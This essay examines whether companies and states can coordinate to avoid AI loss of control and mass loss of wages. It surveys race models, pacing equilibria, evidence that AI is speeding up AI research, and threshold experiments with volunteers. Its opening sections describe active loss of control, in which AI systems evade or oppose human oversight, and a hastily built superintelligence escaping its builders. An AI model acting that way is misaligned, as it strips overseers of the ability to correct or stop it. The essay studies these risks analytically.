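# Can societies coordinate to avoid catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI?

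## The outcomes to be avoided and what coordination means

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that equals or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Success could bring very large benefits, but people could also lose control of AI systems, and most people could lose the ability to earn a living by working. Almost nobody wants either of these outcomes, not even the companies building AI. Coordination means that companies, governments and publics adjust their actions to what the others will do, so that together they avoid a result none of them would choose. This is difficult because a company or country that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals without making anybody safer.

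### Loss of control and loss of wages

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that shape their future. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, quotes this description. The most important part is the lack of a clear path to regaining control. A chatbot that ignores an instruction doesn't meet that condition, because someone can rewrite the instruction or switch the chatbot off. Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, grades events by severity and by how far people can recover from them. A "deviation" causes harm too limited to have national consequences. "Bounded"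 loss of control causes severe damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent.

People can lose control of AI in two ways. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes the distinction from Bengio's review. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, either against their developers' intentions or because somebody built them to. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions because competitors do so or because the systems have earned their trust, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to check. For example, a bank might let a system approve loans, then set lending policy, then manage the bank's reserves. Each step might improve on the staff's work, but after ten years nobody at the bank would know how to do that work.

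People usually picture active loss of control as sudden and passive loss of control as slow, but speed is a separate matter. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering, contrasts a quick, open takeover with threats that accumulate over years until some trigger pushes them past a threshold.

Researchers also disagree about how capable an AI would have to be to cause a loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that some definitions require superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as the ability to set goals and reach them, so people can lose some of it even to quite modest systems. This view fits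 the passive case, in which people lose control gradually, but it also makes it harder to tell an annoyance from a catastrophe.

Loss of wage-earning ability is a state in which most people cannot earn a living by work because machines do the same work for less. It is broader than layoffs in one trade, after which people can often find another job. The fear is that there would be no other jobs, since few employers will keep paying a person $200 a day for work that a machine does for $20. Doubters answer that earlier machines also took over a great deal of work, and people moved to tasks the machines could not do. How far wages could fall therefore depends on whether enough such tasks remain. The outcome becomes a catastrophe only where nothing replaces the wage, since people may also live on pensions, dividends or payments from the state. It also bears on control, because people whose work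 nobody needs cannot exert pressure by striking.

### AI in December 2026

AI models now finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures this with a "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). AI is also speeding up AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration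 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is improving them on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the speed-up probably comes from AI.

That "twice" has a wide margin of error. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. On their main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster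 growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results speeds it up further. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must already be helping researchers. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old pace and overall progress doubles, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output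 grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The assumptions are crude, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Even a doubling can alarm people because, on a naive extrapolation, a speed-up that compounds leads to superintelligence within a year.

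Many people in the industry share the worry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities could outgrow people's ability to understand or control the systems. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Amodei called for a slower pace that September. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

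Sceptics reply that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times those seen inside Google. METR's own tests support the sceptics on tasks whose answers are hard to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though it thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

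These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence is a year away. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it will ever come, and they barely apply to passive loss of control, which requires only that systems be good enough for people to stop checking them.

### Why nobody stops alone

Even if most of those involved would like to go slower, a collective action problem can prevent it. In such a problem, each party does what is best for itself, and the result is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, stresses that this can happen without anyone being foolish or wicked. At a concert, for example, the front row stands up to see better. The row behind then has to stand as well, and soon everyone is standing, less comfortable than before and with no better view.

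The standing crowd is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Anyone who sits down sees only other people's backs. But if people prefer sitting to a slightly better view, a seated crowd may be an equilibrium too, and the same people in the same hall can get stuck in either.

Much of the trouble comes from externalities, the effects of a decision on people other than the one who makes it. Imagine a company that would earn $10 million by releasing an AI model two months early, at a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, ten times what the company would earn. But if the company bears only 1% of that damage, its expected loss is $1 million, so it still expects to profit from releasing early.

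### Two games

Two small games show what coordination has to achieve. In each, developers A and B choose whether to pause or race, and "pause" can mean any agreed slowing. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing gives A one point more either way. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by pausing. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium. A promise to pause does little here, since each side does best by breaking it. A penalty can change this. Suppose an inspector catches a racer with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*. Racing then gives 1 − *qF* more than pausing, so pausing is the better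 choice once *qF* exceeds 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if the inspector catches more than half of those who race.

The second is the assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best to pause if B pauses and to race if B races, so there are two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race. What A should do depends on *p*, the probability A assigns to B pausing.

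- Pausing gives A, on average, 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*.
- Racing gives A, on average, 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Pausing is better when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.5. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If a party that pauses alone gets −2 instead of 1, perhaps because it fears its rival will dominate it, pausing makes sense only when *p* is above 0.8, so two parties that both want the pause can easily fail to achieve it.

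The two tables are identical except that the 3 and the 4 are swapped. The game therefore depends on what A would do if it were certain that B would hold back. A government would race ahead if it expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the rest, but would rather pause too if it expected a hastily built superintelligence to escape its builders. Formal race models add the size of each side's lead and the chance of disaster, but they still depend on the same comparison. Watching the companies compete does not reveal which game they are in. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", but that is true in both games, because a party that pauses alone gets 1 in either table.

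### Common knowledge

In the assurance game, A has to guess what B will do, and B's choice depends on B's guess about A. This is why it matters whether a fact is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. Suppose every tenant in a building would withhold rent over a broken boiler if the others did too. A journalist who interviews them privately learns that they all agree, but each tenant still fears being the only one to act. A show of hands at a tenants' meeting relieves that fear without changing anyone's mind about the boiler, because each tenant sees that the others are willing and knows that they have seen the same thing.

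John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". It does help with that, but its signatories committed no company to anything. In the assurance game, both sides can know that the other would prefer to pause together and still race, if each expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge does not help unless somebody also changes the payoffs.

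### Who can act, and with what

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute reviewed the research on these problems in 2021. Their summary, GCRI's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, lists government regulation, private markets and community self-organising as the main types of solution, and they doubt that any one of them can cover every case. Each party holds some of the tools:

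- Frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the most capable in the world, can delay a model, bind themselves to safety rules or let outsiders inspect their work.
- Chip makers can choose their customers and build in features that help inspectors find out where chips are and what they are doing.
- The United States, home to many of the leading developers, can license them, make them liable for harm and restrict exports of chips.
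- China can direct its own developers, and can join or refuse international limits that would mean much less without it.
- Other states can set conditions for selling AI in their markets, and a few, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, supply chips or chip-making machines that are very hard to replace.
- Publics can vote, protest, boycott products and refuse to work on them, and can press any government to tax the gains from AI and pay people an income.

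## When developers race and when they hold back

A payoff table can show what two developers will do only once it has numbers in it. Formal models of AI races estimate those numbers from the size of a lead, the value of winning and the chance of a disaster. The models reach different conclusions about whether rivals will hold back, mostly because they differ in how bad a disaster is compared with losing and in whether rivals see each other's moves in time to respond.

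### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the earliest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions take time, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome.

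A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity and ranges from 0, when teams don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, which Armstrong and his co-authors thought was close to the truth in 2013. Each of *n* teams then wins with probability 1/*n*. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *µ*, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But the cut also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses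 full safety.

More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety. With *µ* = 2 and full enmity, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers that chance to 20%. A larger *µ* also increases safety, because teams gain less from skipping precautions when skill decides the race.

Disaster becomes more likely when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take risks, since caution would leave it with almost no chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how careful it can be and still win. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, with full enmity. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up can draw level only by cutting its own safety to zero, which makes disaster certain, so it doesn't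 try. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by overtaking. The leader therefore stays at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for each case give the following chances of disaster for *µ* = 2 and full enmity.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

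These patterns have exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When enmity and *µ* are both low, the race is safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

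The model is bleak because it assumes that teams choose once, without being able to respond to one another, and that at full enmity a disaster is no worse for a team than losing. The second assumption would be odd if a disaster meant human extinction.

### Two states that can race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and assumes that a disaster would be far worse than losing the race. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built. A state that pauses runs no such risk and can still reach superintelligence first, so a "pause" in this model is closer to very careful development than to a ban. The 15% figure is an assumption, based loosely on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave disasters of this size at least a 10% chance.

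Four variables determine what the states do:

- The capability gap is the leader's head start, which sets its chance of winning if both states behave alike.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at lower values it shares in the benefits.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. It falls on both states, whichever of them caused it, and it can be 10 or more.
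- Uncertainty concerns what it takes to build superintelligence, and whether anyone can. When it is low, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Suppose two evenly matched states face a winner's advantage of 1 and low uncertainty (0.1 on the authors' scale). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is better than pausing only if *C* is below about 1.6. If the other state is racing, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, so it will pause only if *C* is above about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do whatever the other does.

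The results change when one developer has a lead. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare an even contest with one in which the leader would win nine times out of ten if both developers behaved alike.

| Cost of losing control | Evenly matched | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both race | both race |
| 2 | both pause or both race | leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | both pause or both race | both pause |
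| 10 | both pause | both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call a race that neither state will leave "Preemption", and a pause that both choose anyway "Safe Harmony". "Trust", where either can happen, is the assurance game again. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is likely to win even at a careful pace, so it has little reason to gamble. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing, and with the cost set at 2, it thinks the risk is worth taking. The leader's pause reduces the danger from 15% if both race to about 5%, but the laggard doesn't follow its example, which is worrying for anyone who hopes the leading country can make the world safe by setting one.

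Pausing is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage or when a sprint is less certain to succeed. For evenly matched states, cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, since a state that isn't sure a sprint will succeed has less reason to sprint.

No government knows *C*, so each acts on its own estimate of the cost. Two governments with the same technology and the same rival may therefore fall in different rows of the table. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost has been rising since 2023. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that November, the government safety institutes that followed, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity. This is weak evidence about the thresholds because it shows that people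 are worried, but not how a government weighs that worry against losing to a rival. The perceived value of winning may also have risen just as fast. Roussel and colleagues think there is still little room for a moratorium. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

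### Pacing without a government

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models whether companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. In the model, two firms see each other's progress and can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a standstill) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, which is the only harm the firms consider.

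As an illustration, with time measured in years, suppose the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3, profits grow at 0.2 when both race, and *g* is 0.5. Above the threshold, disaster arrives at a constant rate *h*.

- Pacing means moving at half speed, so profits grow at 0.1. A stream of profit that starts at 1 is then worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5.
- Racing doubles the growth, but the stream may stop at any moment, which works like extra discounting. It is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + *h*) = 1/(0.1 + *h*).

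Without any risk, racing would be worth 10. Racing and pacing are worth the same at *h* = 0.1, roughly a one-in-ten chance of disaster each year. Above that, both firms would be better off pacing.

Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm would gain by accelerating alone. As in the prisoner's dilemma, it isn't enough that both would be better off pacing. Here the rival sees the acceleration and matches it at once, so the firm that accelerates first gains no lead and gets the value of a race, 1/(0.1 + *h*). Pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium as soon as both firms prefer it to racing. Unfortunately, racing can remain an equilibrium too.

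To find out when racing stops being an equilibrium, split the 0.2 into its parts. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *β*. Let these be 0.4 and 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), here 0.1, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If *h* is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, here 0.2, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
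- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

At *h* = 0.15, pacing is worth 5 and racing 4, yet two firms that expect each other to race will race. If they are level, a firm that slows down alone gains no safety, because its rival then sets the frontier. A firm with a lead can gain some by holding the frontier at the threshold until the other catches up. In one of the paper's examples from the middle region, a leader that does this against a rival that never slows gets 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. Above the upper limit, slowing down gives the leader more than racing, so it slows down whatever its rival does.

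Faster safety research helps because firms then give up less growth by keeping to its pace, so a smaller danger is enough to make them do it. If *g* rises to 0.75, both limits fall by half, to 0.05 and 0.1.

The firms also have to start close to the threshold. If they are level but already above it, they face the risk for as long as they wait for safety to catch up. The formulas imply that they will wait at most about a year at *h* = 0.15 and a little over two years at *h* = 0.3. If safety is further behind than that, they race. This counts against putting off pacing until the danger is plain, because safety may by then be too far behind for the firms to wait.

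### When rivals can hide their progress

A company may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and releasing it. With this lag, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival finds out and keeps that lead in the race that follows. With the numbers above and *h* = 0.11, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than about six months. At *h* = 0.15 the limit is about three years, and from 0.2 upwards pacing can survive any lag. Secrecy is most damaging when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. In such cases, firms can gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on what they have built but not released. Fudenberg and Koh probably understate the problem because they assume that unreleased AI causes no harm, when people could lose control of a system inside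 the company that built it.

More knowledge of rivals raises the risk in *Racing to the precipice* but lowers it in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The results are compatible because the teams in the older model choose once and can use what they know only to calculate how far to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, so their knowledge works as a deterrent. AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the newer assumption is more realistic for them. A secret government project in its last months would look more like the older model.

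Much also depends on whether a firm that stops can start again. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, stopping is final. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they observe each other imperfectly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will quit first.

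### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows how one game can turn into the other. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of thinking.) The paper starts with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. A developer gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the paper then revises them in three steps.

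| | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma, however dangerous a mutual race becomes, so everything depends on what a lone racer would win.

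Supporters of racing think the winner would gain nearly everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) was reportedly read by policymakers in Washington, expects superintelligence to give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. A country with slightly better AI than its rival may not be able to dominate it, and a long lead is hard to keep. Foreign spies can steal a model, because AI companies reach only the second or third of five security levels, and stopping the best-equipped states requires the fifth. A rival that saw defeat coming might also sabotage or bomb the data centres. The last row of the table is less convincing because it counts the benefits of cooperation that the two sides have yet to achieve as benefits of restraint, although the authors say that only the order of the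 numbers matters.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and argue that this makes racing to build it foolish. If one state is about to gain the power to disarm another's nuclear forces, the other has cause to attack first. To be decisive, the AI would also have to improve too suddenly for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Losing control of an AI that can defeat any army would be disastrous. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's courts and parliament as easily as a foreign enemy.

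On this view, even the winner of a race does badly. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. By the calculation used for the assurance game in the previous section, restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the other side holds back exceeds one in nine. In the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, the threshold is one in three. With payoffs like these, fairly crude ways of observing a rival would be enough to justify restraint. But the one-in-nine threshold is so low because the payoff for mutual restraint is set at 10, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured.

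The formal models suggest that both camps can be right, at different levels of perceived danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that put the hazard below the lower limit cannot sustain restraint, while firms that put it somewhat higher are in something close to an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues' thresholds work the same way for states. People who put the risk of losing control at 1% will therefore see a different game in the same facts than people who put it at 30%. Several chief executives have publicly supported pacing, which fits an assurance game but doesn't show that they are in one, since a firm in a prisoner's dilemma also has nothing to lose by saying it would slow down if everybody did.

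### When a rival's victory seems worse than the risk

A government can take the danger seriously and still race if it fears its rival more. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has written that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

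Katzke and Futerman show that such a choice can follow from ordinary reasoning. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would cause human extinction. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one. If American leaders think Chinese domination is as bad as extinction, they will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Assuming that China would keep control of its system, the reasoning fails if they think extinction is more than twice as bad as domination. Many people would say it is far more than twice as bad, since a conquered country may one day recover. When scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Others would answer that a dictatorship armed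 with superintelligence might never fall.

The 20% deserves as much attention as the 10% because it isn't fixed. China is more likely to race if the United States does, and might be less likely to if there is an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, but they think no state is ever in that situation.

Aschenbrenner's better argument for racing is that a long lead makes safety easier to achieve. A country two years ahead can use some of that time to make its systems safe, then negotiate from strength. The clear-leader column in the table of Roussel and colleagues' results gives this some support, since a leader that is comfortably ahead often prefers to pause. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that the plan needs a lot to go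 right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, and would then have to accept American terms. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. The American government has also allowed sales of some advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were in a race for survival. However, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan rather than a national programme, but American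 officials may find it hard to tell the difference.

*Against racing to AGI*, Rendall and colleagues' paper and Roussel and colleagues' model are all on this side of the debate, but they share an author, Dung, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

### What the models leave out

The models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh have only two players. This is a fair simplification for states, because the United States and China have most of the computing power and talent, but it is too optimistic for companies. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that each rival, independently, will hold back, and that a single racer is enough to end a pause. With one rival, the developer can be 90% sure that the pause will hold. With nine, it can be only 39% sure, which is below the 50% threshold for a pause in the previous section's assurance game.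 The least cautious developer then sets the pace for all. A state also does not decide as one person. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government faces a presidential election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer decade.

All three models also assume that the players agree about the danger. If firm A in the pacing example believes *h* is 0.3 and firm B believes it is 0.05, then racing is worth 1/0.15, or about 6.7, to B, and pacing only 5. B therefore races even if it is certain that A will not. A's restraint then protects nobody, whichever firm is right about the risk, because B sets the frontier. Assuming agreement may be the most damaging of the models' simplifications, because experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of six, and the people who end up running AI companies are unlikely to be the most worried.

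Finally, these models assume that a disaster hurts everyone alike, which gives even selfish developers a reason to hold back. That assumption is reasonable for a superintelligence that nobody can stop. It fits a blackout or an epidemic badly, because the company responsible might suffer little of the harm. It also fits passive loss of control poorly, because there is no single moment at which profits end. It doesn't fit the loss of wage-earning ability at all. If AI takes over most paid work, the companies that sell it could grow very rich while other people lose their incomes. That harm would never enter the developers' payoffs, so two firms like those in Fudenberg and Koh's model would have no reason to slow down to avoid it, even if it were certain.

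## What people do in experiments that mimic a shared catastrophe

People are less predictable than race models assume. Players in those models choose whatever benefits them most, but some people give money away when they would gain by keeping it, and some groups lose money that every member wanted to save. Researchers have therefore paid volunteers to play games in which a group suffers a heavy loss unless its members contribute enough money beforehand. They designed most of these games with climate change in mind, but the same structure fits any disaster that several parties must prevent together.

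### A loss everyone can see coming

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known of these games in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). They put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, then saw the others' contributions. If a group collected €120 by the end, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their savings with a probability they had known from the start. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

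| Chance of losing everything | Expected payoff if nobody gives | Payoff if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The groups at 10% acted reasonably, since saving the money would have cost more than it was worth. The results at 90% are more worrying, because half the groups failed even though they knew the target, the deadline and the odds. At that level of risk the students were in an assurance game. One student's €40 could not reach the target alone, so a student who expected the others to give nothing did best to give nothing too. The students also had no way to discuss a plan.

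### When nobody knows where the limit is

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate and varied what they knew. Their 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip paid each of the ten players €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge of their own contribution.

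Eight of ten groups reached the threshold of 150 chips when they knew it in advance. In each of the two that missed it, one player had bought far less than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, as all ten groups succeeded when it could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups on average proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought only 77. All ten of these groups suffered the catastrophe, as did ten more that knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss.

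When the threshold is known to be 150 chips, a player has no reason to cheat if the others have bought their share. Suppose nine players have bought 15 chips each. The tenth can reach the threshold by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. She spends €6 and gets €0.75 back through the 5-cent payments, so she pays €5.25 to avoid losing €15. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett describes this as nature enforcing the agreement.

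If the threshold could instead lie anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, only 200 chips guarantee safety, or 20 from each player. Suppose the other nine have bought their 20, and the tenth is deciding whether to buy her last expensive chip. It would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which saves her 15 cents on average. With the 5-cent payment, she would get 20 cents for her €1, so she doesn't buy it, even though it would be worth 20 cents to each of the ten players, or €2 in all. Every player reasons the same way, and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. They have no reason to buy the cheap chips either. If everyone bought only those, the group would have 100, the bottom of the range, where a chip that costs 10 cents returns only 5 cents to its buyer.

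In general, if the range is *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is more than its €1 price only if *w* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges narrower and wider than that.

| Threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups that made sure of safety | Players who kept their pledge |
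|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Groups stopped succeeding when the range was widened by just five chips at each end. The last column suggests that trust depended on the incentives, because similar students who made similar promises mostly kept them when doing so was in their interest.

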